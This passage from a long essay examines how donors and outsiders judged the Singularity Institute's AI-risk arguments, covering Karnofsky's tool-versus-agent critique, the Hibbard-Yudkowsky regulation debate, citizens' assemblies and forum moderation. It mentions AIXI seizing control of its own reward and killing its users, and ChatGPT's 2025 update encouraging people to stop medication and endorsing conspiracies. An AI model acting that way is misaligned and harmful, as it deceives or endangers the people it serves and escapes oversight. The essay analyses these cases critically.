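Karnofsky put his objections to the specialists and looked at their replies, rather than assuming he knew better. That is a reasonable way to decide when to stop deferring, but it takes a great deal of time. Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, alone run to more than a million words.

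Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could run as a tool, which would be much safer and would let people experiment before they trusted it with anything. He was bothered that the Institute had published practically nothing about this possibility. He had earlier described such a system in an email to Tallinn, a well-informed supporter, who thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

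The second half of the review assessed the Institute's people. The Institute was not repeating something that had worked before, so Karnofsky felt he had to put a lot of weight on its general competence. He thought that claims with such enormous implications, if argued well, ought to have attracted more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views, and he gathered from their talks that they disagreed. Thiel wanted faster innovation, while Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Perhaps they supported the Institute because they liked its conference. Karnofsky said clear statements from them supporting its arguments would move him somewhat.

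He also looked for what he called feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. He thought most charities had too few. The Institute's announced goals ranged from a new website to more papers, and he saw no target that would have shown it was failing.

The Institute's belief in its own rationality bothered Karnofsky more. It was about to spin off a group to teach rationality to others. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play. He thought successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power would be better evidence. He also thought the belief did harm, because people who blame disagreement on others' poor reasoning have no reason to improve their own arguments. In 2009, thieves had stolen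 $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. By that reasoning, a donor would hardly need to ask about competence. Karnofsky and the Institute's leading figures all rejected it.

Karnofsky's review contains a tension that he did not discuss. He asked for better endorsements, but he also imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the safety of the Institute's AI. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the AI on, because untested complex plans usually fail. No number of endorsements would therefore have satisfied him on the technical claim. They could only help with the smaller question of whether the Institute deserved money to work on the problem.

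### What the Institute conceded

Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft of the review and told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the Institute had never clearly answered in writing. In comments on the published review, he listed what the Institute had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. He wrote that a *Dummies* guide to running non-profits covered much of what was missing. When he first phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

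Karnofsky had inferred much of this from outside. A new director has some reason to make the past look bad, but he also needed donations, which gave him a reason not to, and the theft was real. Judging the organisation by checkable signs had worked.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague, which had been much of Goertzel's complaint. He also acknowledged that it had few impressive endorsements, though as far as he knew it hadn't tried very hard to get them. But the leading AI textbook, he noted, now spent several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. He thought the staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated their own rationality.

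He rejected success as the test of rationality. He wrote that research showed rationality predicts success only weakly, and that anyone who wanted success more reliably should inherit a billion dollars. He is right that a lack of success is weak evidence of poor reasoning. But Karnofsky was asking for some positive evidence of unusual ability, and this answer provided none.

Muehlhauser pointed out that a group making forecasts 30 years ahead can't expect feedback to correct it quickly. He then praised the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which did the same kind of work and had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards. This suggests that the Singularity Institute could have earned similar papers and awards.

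In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered the technical objection by arguing that building a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent. A tool that explains its plans has to model its user and choose what to tell them, and that choice can go wrong in much the same ways as an action. It might also recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer when no human could confirm that the resulting protein would fold as promised. On the Institute's silence about tool AI, he noted that McCarthy, Minsky and other well-known figures hadn't thought of it as the obvious solution. This appeal to famous researchers was fair because he used it only to show that the Institute had not been negligent.

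Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that the world needs full-time specialists in AI safety. He said he did not mean this as an argument from authority. He argued that people who haven't studied a subject don't know what they are missing, and that Karnofsky should recognise this from donors who see no point in studying which charities work. Yudkowsky granted that finding out who has the missing knowledge is a problem, but he offered no solution.

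His readers had that problem immediately. One reader, pleeppleep, felt like "an independent everyman watching a political debate" and was swayed by each point that sounded sensible. Another thought the core points weren't very technical. A third replied that Yudkowsky's whole case was that judging requires technical understanding, which left readers without it to go by presentation and style.

A year after discounting his intuitions about AI, Karnofsky was debating the details of AIXI in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's plan and print it in readable form, so that people could inspect it before anyone acted on it. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes its predictions by combining a vast number of programs, and that nobody would know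 what any of them represented.

Karnofsky also brought two technically trained friends, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, to a meeting with Yudkowsky in October 2013 (MIRI 2014). Karnofsky asked about strategy, while Amodei and Steinhardt pressed Yudkowsky on engineering. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Amodei asked why safety had to begin with low-level parts such as a vision system. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to put a well-understood learning algorithm into a Friendly AI, but would worry about one that bred new programs in a way nobody could follow. They did not agree, but Karnofsky heard people who knew the engineering test Yudkowsky's answers.

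### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky reported that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. By then he was directing large grants for the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (also 2016), he announced that the project would place a bigger bet on this cause than on its other areas.

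Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes his 2012 reasoning at greater length. He had assumed that an important subject would have a community of credentialed experts. He reasoned that if those experts didn't endorse the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that the counterargument concerned tools and agents.

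Karnofsky could test this hypothesis, and between 2013 and 2015 it failed. He moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. From what they told him, their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's topics or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete reason for dismissing the danger. Then in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more carefully put. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it received a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw didn't convince him, and none of those from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference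 on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He did not count the open letter that followed the conference as a clear endorsement, because its wording was so broad.

He changed his mind mainly because of how the experts behaved when someone showed them the argument. Technical developments also mattered. According to Open Philanthropy's account, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also guessed that it would generally be possible to see how a system reached its answers, but deep learning made this extremely hard. The Institute, by then renamed MIRI, had also improved its operations.

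He no longer thought he had been waiting for the right experts to speak. He now believed that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. From then on, he would be less inclined to count a lack of expert endorsement against an argument. He did not think his earlier view had been careless, since it had taken new observations to change it, and he allowed that his new view might be just as flawed.

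Karnofsky had treated the silence of experts who had never looked at a warning as if they had studied and rejected it, so their silence meant less than he had supposed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that experts who have studied a warning reject it 95% of the time if it is false and 30% of the time if it is true. Their rejection then cuts the odds that it is true to about a third of what they were. But experts who have never looked at it might ignore a false warning 95% of the time and a true one 90% of the time, so their silence hardly changes the odds.

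His new evidence also has weak points. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, but he was not an expert, and a lack of good objections to a warning is not the same as evidence for it. Much of what he knew about AI researchers' opinions came through friends. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence.

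### What endorsements and results can show

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007 and accepted its importance around 2015. He later said that the experts' lack of interest in those years had been very weak evidence about whether the argument was sound. Anyone who waits for endorsements accepts a similar delay, and a donor who had waited for Hinton's would have waited until 2023. The delay does little harm if the danger is distant, but it could be fatal in a hard takeoff, which was Yudkowsky's reason for not waiting.

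People also copy endorsements from each other. If ten people check a claim separately, and each is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 1,024. But if nine of them simply trust the tenth, their agreement only doubles the odds. Tallinn's support was partly copied, and so, no doubt, was some of the praise for *Superintelligence*. Asking exactly what endorsers agreed to, as Karnofsky did with Thiel and Kurzweil, gives some protection against this. His search for counterarguments gave more, because a single good one would have counted no matter how many people had copied the opposite opinion.

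Results are harder to copy, but only a working AI of the kind in dispute would settle the matter. In 2011 Karnofsky proposed speech recognition and translation as substitutes. Success there would have shown that the Institute's staff could build things, but not that they could foresee what a far more capable machine would do, and it might have sped up that machine's development. By 2016 he had lost some confidence in such tests. According to Open Philanthropy's account, people with strong achievements are often too busy to think about unusual questions, and successful machine learning researchers had not necessarily reflected on the long-term risks of their work.

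He had also become less strict about feedback loops. When he read history, he was surprised by how often thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had reached views far ahead of their time by fairly simple reasoning. He knew that people remember the thinkers who turned out to be right, and he tried to allow for that, but a donor can't learn from a handful of famous cases how often such reasoning fails.

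Smaller results are possible before the machine exists. Yudkowsky reported that Hutter, after some discussion with the Institute's staff, had realised that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Hutter had specified his design in exact mathematics, so other people could check the flaw. Yudkowsky offered to show a neutral judge how any proposed tool AI would go wrong, once someone had written down its mathematics. If both sides accepted the judge, a donor could have learned something from such a contest without following every step. But the contest would have tested only the ability to find faults in a design on paper, and the Institute was also asking for money to produce a design without faults.

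## The case for giving the public a say

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was less worried about whether the Institute's staff were competent than about who would own the AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he sent to SL4 on 9 May 2003, he predicted that corporations and governments would set the values of the most powerful AIs, whatever their researchers wanted. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would buy, copy or seize them, and the dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000. Hibbard was broadly right about who would build the largest systems. He thought only a strong public movement could make these organisations protect everyone's interests, by pushing the government to regulate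 AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and he trusted the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard answered that history gives reason not to rely on anyone's good intentions.

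He also complained that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for any of them, so the programmers or the AI itself would decide what they meant. Only an AI that was already superintelligent could apply the Institute's full definition of friendliness, and until then the programmers would supply the values. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still build an AI that served the company. Readers could check this complaint by looking for the definitions, without knowing whether the design would work.

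### Error or selfishness

Yudkowsky replied the next day. He agreed that the theory was incomplete and was alarmed that he did not have the full specification. But he thought Hibbard was worrying about the wrong danger, because few people want to destroy the world and the threat came from people who would do it by accident.

He argued that there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, which was the easy part. People who didn't know how would get an AI that did something other than what they had asked for, so they would be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also thought that no rules he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the rules themselves, and that forcing Friendly AI on somebody who opposed it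 was hopeless.

The weak point is his assumption about character. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "small and mean". His only support for this was the claim that such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, and find a way to cooperate. But people can understand that puzzle and still want more than their share.

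Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard and rejected. One was that AIs would arrive gradually, with no first one and no hard takeoff. Another was that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He was willing to treat AI as an ordinary political issue if it really had settings that officials understood and citizens disagreed about.

Hibbard denied holding several of these views, but he defended government inspection by pointing to nuclear power. Government workers already checked the safety of reactor designs, and Americans who doubted that safety had decided through their political process to stop building new plants. He did not say that regulating AI would be simple or certain to work, but he said that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without a successful political movement. He offered no more calculation for this claim than Yudkowsky had for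 a hard takeoff.

Another SL4 member, Samantha Atkins, thought Hibbard's faith in the American public was touching and undeserved. She wrote on 21 May that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard later wrote that the Institute's contempt for the democratic process stood out in the debate and reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

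Goertzel thought the real disagreement was about how fast AI would advance. In a message of 23 May, which Hibbard quoted, he contrasted people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely with people who expected a soft one, in which AI approaches human ability gradually, leaving time for regulation and careful peer review. He expected something in between, which did not reassure him.

Hibbard's answer fits the diagnosis, since he thought that the first intelligent machines could be decades away and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them. He also thought that regulating research in 2003 would do more harm than good, and that political demand for rules would come when machines began to surprise people. But timing explains only part of the dispute, because Atkins's objection and Hibbard's question about who owns the AI would matter whether AI took a week or a century.

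### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said that every supporter had so far failed to do so. Hibbard answered with a draft three days later. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and expected professionals to improve on the draft.

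His rule covered any machine that learned and could perform more than a set number of operations a second, a
threshold he guessed might be 10<sup>15</sup>. Such a machine's only initial goal had to be human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language after training by experts on human behaviour. To enforce the rule, the government would watch chip factories, which are few, and powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI designers. A stricter version let only a government project build such machines, while a looser one let private projects get licences if inspectors worked inside their design teams.

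This met the first half of the challenge, because officials can count chips and operations. The number is now outdated, since a single high-end AI chip exceeds it. The second half was harder, because whether an AI with that goal would be safe is a technical question, which Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing about in 2006. A well-meaning public could have voted for the rule and enforced it strictly, yet been wrong about its effects.

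### The right to decide and the ability to judge

Hibbard made two claims without separating them. He wrote that anyone who respects people enough to want a safe Singularity for them should also ask for their consent, which is a claim about who has the right to decide. He also wrote that the public generally protects its own interests against powerful people and institutions, which is a claim about how well the public decides. Atkins's list of things Americans don't know counts only against the second claim.

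Experts can be right about a risk without being entitled to decide for the public. Suppose Americans were wrong to stop building nuclear reactors, because the coal they burned instead killed more people. That wouldn't have entitled nuclear engineers to build the plants anyway. Doctors accept a similar limit when a patient refuses an operation that would save her life.

Unlike a patient, whose refusal mostly affects her, American voters who approved a dangerous AI project would be accepting the risk for everyone else on Earth. If the right to decide comes from bearing the risk, one country's voters can't make that decision alone. Hibbard's proposal relied on elected national governments, though he hoped that democracies would learn to work together and called the countries outside any agreement "a disturbing problem".

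Some decisions also need knowledge that most voters lack. If a design will kill everyone, a majority vote for it won't prevent that. Hibbard replied that regulators, rather than voters, would inspect designs, that many of them would be as clever as the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that the designers would have to convince them. But in 2003 the main shortage was of experience rather than intelligence, since nobody had worked with seed AI. The stronger part of his answer is that the designers would bear the burden of proof, because an inspector who can't tell whether a design is safe can still refuse permission.

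Hibbard's original worry also applies to leaving the decision to those who have the knowledge, because they have interests of their own, such as profit, funding or simply seeing their ideas tried. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, raise the same problem about a recent promise by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. The companies would engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, would have little reason to trust a favourable verdict. Landemore and Tang would rather have a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. That independence, rather than technical knowledge, would be the members'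 main qualification.

Xiyue (2026) proposes a narrower division of labour in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Citizens would decide what they value and how much risk they will bear, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions had kept to those limits. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because that work must be fast and sometimes secret.

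This sensibly avoids asking citizens questions they can't answer, but it still leaves them dependent on experts. Suppose an assembly decides to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Somebody must then judge whether a particular project exceeds that limit, and because experts' estimates of the danger differ enormously, whoever supplies the estimate makes most of the decision.

### Users as witnesses

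Lay people do know more than experts about one subject, their own experiences. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Who is the public?* (2026) that people have important things to report about their experiences with AI, that decision makers seldom listen, and that evaluations can change decisions. She therefore proposes turning public feedback into evaluations of AI systems.

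The idea resembles Collins and Evans's point about the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who had relevant experience but no certificates. It also has an older source in political theory. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on letting the public test generative AI for faults, draws on the debate between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey over how far ordinary citizens can govern. Dewey thought the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

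*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system might work. People affected by a particular AI system report what they think went wrong. An administrator, who could be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, combines the reports over time and looks for patterns. Certain kinds of pattern, specified in advance, lead to action. One bad experience proves little, but if clinicians keep reporting that an AI note-taker makes mistakes when recording visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital can warn its maternity staff and tell the manufacturer.

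A system for the public to report AI harms could be modeled on the US system for reporting harmful events after vaccination. Officials compare the number of reports with the number they would expect without the vaccine, and investigate if there are too many. They don't have to accept each patient's view of what caused the illness. An AI version would need a similar baseline, which may be hard to find for harms such as chatbots encouraging delusions.

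Their main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not spotted the problem beforehand, and it withdrew the update about a week later. The episode partly supports both sides of the 2003 argument. A company had set the personality of an AI used by a vast number of people, as Hibbard expected, and the result was not what it intended, as Yudkowsky feared. Users, rather than government inspectors or specialists in Friendly AI, noticed the problem.

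But these complaints reached OpenAI because they spread widely, and Dai and colleagues point out that social media will miss problems that are subtler or less entertaining. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which Dai presented at her workshop, analyzes posts from a Reddit forum for users and is meant as a proof of concept. It describes public feedback as a way to find "unknown unknowns" and suggests building platforms for that purpose.

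Dai acknowledges that it is hard to say who "the public" is. People who post about ChatGPT are only some of its users, and it also affects people who don't use it. Records of conversations do not show why people used the system or what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can ask about this in a formal study, but studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how that affects who takes part. Dai would not trust opinion polls to more than one significant figure, but she thinks they can show that something is wrong.

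Users' reports are also of limited help in judging the risk claim, because users can report only harm that has already happened to them. In 2003, they could not have told a donor anything about seed AI.

### What happens when citizens deliberate

Atkins was judging people who had not studied the subject. Organisers of deliberation experiments give ordinary people information and time, then see what they conclude. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an experiment that the centre ran with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The centre is part of a technical university in Lausanne.

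The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend. The organisers then used a weighted lottery to pick 40 of the volunteers, aiming to match the population on age, sex, education and politics. University-educated people made up 44% of respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of those picked. The lottery therefore more than corrected for the volunteers' higher level of education, but it could not correct for whatever led nine in ten people not to reply.

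The 40 participants met for four days over two weekends. They heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, from two members of the Swiss parliament and from a civil society group, and questioned the speakers. They then worked in small groups, voted on which issues mattered most, and drafted 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

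These proposals are coherent, and they are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly. They mostly concern the strategic claim and the values within it. In the earlier questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the 20 proposals deals directly with that danger, though the preamble asks for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

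In an exit survey, 39 participants reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the effect of deliberation, because the group was small and the organisers describe no comparison group. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, compares 202 people from across the United States who discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law in October 2025 with 273 who did not take part. An earlier experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues also had a control group. Participants in the experiment became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about concrete uses, according to a summary on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

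A larger forum, with 503 participants in the United States and India, discussed AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about their use in medicine and finance. They were open to those uses if, for example, the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the forum, and academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

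Learning more about AI does not necessarily make people like it more. Kestin and Soares (2026) found a shift towards alarm at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The 89 people who answered both surveys heard a talk and a two-sided conversation, followed by questions. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend and were already worried, and a single event is very different from four days of deliberation. Still, in both cases the audience moved towards the hosts' likely view.

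Neither shift shows that people had become better judges of the danger, since nobody yet knows the right answer. The Swiss result shows why it matters who briefs an assembly. One of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. The participants may have had good reasons for this, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people new to a subject can more easily notice that a speaker is rude or one-sided than that every speaker has left out an important argument.

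## How forum rules and recruitment decided whose judgement counted

The organisers of the Swiss assembly used a lottery to find 40 people who resembled the population, whereas Yudkowsky was looking for a few very unusual people. Around 2003 he wrote a recruitment page, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, for the team that was meant to one day build the Singularity Institute's AI, and he designed it to put most readers off. Over the following years, he and the members of SL4 and LessWrong also decided what newcomers had to read before anyone took their objections seriously, whose comments others would see, and who could take part.

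Any group that wants to get work done has to select its members. Agreement among those members should count for something with an outsider if the selectors can recognise good judges of AI projects, but for very little if they mostly let in people who already agree with them.

### A page written to scare people away

Yudkowsky set the standard for the core team so high that, as one reader later summarised it, the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. He thought he might also be able to split off some routine programming, for which he wanted experienced "True Hackers" with a steady output. He warned that competition for the few places open to "nongeniuses" would be very tight. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he wouldn't hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them. He explained that much of the recruitment page was there to scare people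 away. He said that anyone with "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics" would find much of it obvious, and that the people he eventually hired would have needed only a hint.

The joke about doctorates fits Yudkowsky's general case against credentials, but the remark about ethics probably had more effect on who was selected. A programmer who found his view of the Singularity obvious already shared it. Someone who had thought hard about the subject and disagreed would fail this test, as would someone who had never thought about it.

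In 2017 the programmer Jeff Kaufman asked machine learning researchers what they thought of work on the risks from superintelligence. Many didn't know anyone was doing it. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (Kaufman, 2017) reports that one who did know had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and of everything connected with him, including effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. As an example, the researcher cited the recruitment page, which was "clearly written by a crank". Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. When Kaufman asked Yudkowsky about the page, Yudkowsky skimmed it and treated it as a scientist might treat an old paper whose conclusions he no longer holds, not as something to retract.

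One person's reaction to a 14-year-old page is weak evidence about MIRI in 2017, and Kaufman left open whether he should count it at all. He noted that the page was much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's recent work, which is probably why it did so much damage. The researcher also disliked *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, so the objection wasn't only to the tone, but Kaufman didn't know enough to say whether that criticism was fair.

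Some LessWrong readers had been put off by Yudkowsky's statement that the team would probably program in Java. One compared it to announcing a plan for a time machine and adding that the supplies would come from Target. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a fast enough language other than C++ that large companies had thoroughly debugged. He had since concluded that "AI is not a coding problem", which makes programming output seem a doubtful criterion for choosing recruits.

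The page scared people away, including some the Institute wanted. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Anna Salamon (2009) wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had held back from contacting the Institute for fear of not being "good enough". She asked hesitant readers to apply anyway and leave any rejection to the Institute. One reader answered that the seed AI page, or one like it, had smacked of "only the cool kids can play with us". Another said it had discouraged him too, and that he had applied that day. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the page for the final programming team, not for everyone who wanted to help, and that it needed updating.

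So the page had been sorting readers partly by self-confidence, which is a poor substitute for judgement. Yudkowsky had reason to know this from the AGI conferences.

Salamon's programme was gentler. Fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the summer of 2009 in a house in Santa Clara, and one of them, a Swedish software developer who had worried that he lacked talent, ended up working on papers and a forecasting website. The next call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), included the words "Don't be intimidated". The Institute paid for food, lodging and, if necessary, flights, but not wages, and one reader pointed out that he could hardly take a month off work on those terms. Salamon also still recruited on LessWrong, where most applicants would already have encountered the Institute's arguments and liked them enough to keep reading the site.

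One reader of the 2009 call asked why the Institute didn't look for people at Google, Intel or IBM instead. Yudkowsky replied, "Not nearly high-end enough". He wanted people who had excelled in the International Math Olympiad or programming olympiads, along with other young stars and some older ones. He argued that nobody had the professional skills he needed, so he looked for proof of talent and fast learning.

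This was a better test than the 2003 one. Olympiad results are public and hard to fake, and contestants don't have to agree with Yudkowsky about anything. But a doctoral student who had known many stars of the programming olympiad doubted that their skill at small problems carried over to AI research, which requires building up a body of work and guessing which directions will be fruitful. It is even less clear that this skill carries over to judging danger, because in an olympiad somebody has already stated the problem precisely and knows the answer, and the contestant gets a mark within days.

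### Required reading

In 2010 a reader in Germany asked other members of LessWrong, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, what had convinced them that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) was right. He could follow many of the individual arguments, but he couldn't tell whether the whole structure was more than a "castle in the air". He saw no peer review, yet people were giving considerable sums. He also asked why Hanson, Kurzweil and Minsky weren't doing everything they could to warn people if the danger was so great.

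In reply, Yudkowsky told the reader to study the debate with Hanson, Drexler's *Nanosystems* and a series of his own essays on quantum mechanics. He said the reader hadn't read enough in key places to expect to judge the whole case for himself. He also said scientists had no reason to peer-review very long arguments that would bring them no prestige. Somebody who kept reading, he said, would either come to sense that the reasoning was better than any he had seen before, or follow the arguments well enough to stop worrying about what others thought. He allowed that neither might happen ("or, well, you won't").

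Required reading is useful because members who have to correct the same mistake every week will get tired of it and stop. The reader, for example, had written of AI that was "exponential" and "evolving", and Yudkowsky pointed out that his own argument denied both, since he expected growth faster than exponential and thought natural selection had nothing to do with it. Another LessWrong commenter noted that a point the community has refuted many times is still new to the person raising it, and thought this was a reason to write a list of answers to common questions.

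But much of this reading was by the man whose claims were in doubt. The standard was still the one from 2002, "either you get it or you don't", with a longer reading list. The reader calculated that if he first finished his formal education, the background material and then all of LessWrong, he might as well not donate for five years.

Another member wrote, more bluntly, that Yudkowsky was one of the smartest people on the planet and had given about 14 years to the subject, whereas the reader by his own admission lacked "the educational achievements necessary to evaluate his work". This was an odd defence, since Yudkowsky himself had refused to get a degree. The reader asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky was so smart without being equally smart. The Institute had a larger problem, because if people without the right education can't evaluate the work, then many of its supporters couldn't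 either, and their support was no evidence in the work's favour.

Someone else told him, "I think you just want a brochure." He replied that he knew the arguments and had donated, but wanted a single document that laid out the premises, the probabilities and the references. He said that academics he had tried to interest had skimmed the site and found an internal logic but nothing to check it against. The reader was right about this without the education he was supposed to need. Goertzel made much the same complaint that October, and Muehlhauser later conceded much of it.

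Some members engaged with the reader, whose post drew more than 500 comments. One member forwarded it to the AI researcher Gary Drescher, whom the reader had named, to ask for his opinion. Another passed on an estimate from Hanson, who doubted that a hard takeoff would happen but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind between 1% and 50%. The reader thanked that member and said this was the kind of informed outside opinion he had been missing.

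### Votes and moderators

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, posted in April 2009, soon after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky argued for keeping people out of forums. He wrote that a good discussion attracts a fool, who does the most harm if he is fairly articulate, because the regulars feel they have to answer him. The discussion then gets duller. The members with the highest standards, who also have the best alternatives, leave first, and weaker members replace them. He also argued that academics find censorship shocking only because universities already keep most people out with fees and grades.

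He had seen this happen on the early internet, and the mechanism is believable. On an open list, mistaken people with plenty of time can outnumber knowledgeable people who are busy with their jobs.

LessWrong readers did much of the screening by voting comments up or down. By 2012 the default settings collapsed any comment that scored below −3, so people had to click to read it. Yudkowsky's advice to voters was less convincing than his account of decline. Some hesitated to downvote a comment because they worried that they merely disagreed with its conclusion or disliked its author. He urged them to downvote it anyway, betting that the comment was poor at least nine times in ten. He gave no evidence for that figure, and he was asking the most scrupulous voters to stop checking for the bias that would make the votes misleading.

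He also thought a community that really needs to question its moderators is probably not worth saving, and that people who dislike the person in charge should leave. Leaving is easy online, but an outsider who later reads the forum won't see the objections of the people who left.

### The removal of Richard Loosemore

The best-known case is older than LessWrong. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher who later taught mathematics and physics at Wells College, had been objecting on SL4 to the Institute's picture of AI since about 2005. The Institute assumed that an advanced AI would pursue a *utility function*, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Loosemore thought that such a system would probably be too unstable to reach human-level intelligence, and that a different kind of motivation might be both stable and safe.

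A separate quarrel ended his time on the list. In 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of his chapter on biases in judging global risks. It described a famous experiment in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

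Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, challenged the usual interpretation. He argued that in ordinary conversation, people who hear the two options together will take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which makes their answer sensible. Yudkowsky replied in August that this was an old idea that experimenters had refuted many times, and told him to read the literature. Yudkowsky was largely right. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, had tried a version that said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fewer people made the error, but more than half still did.

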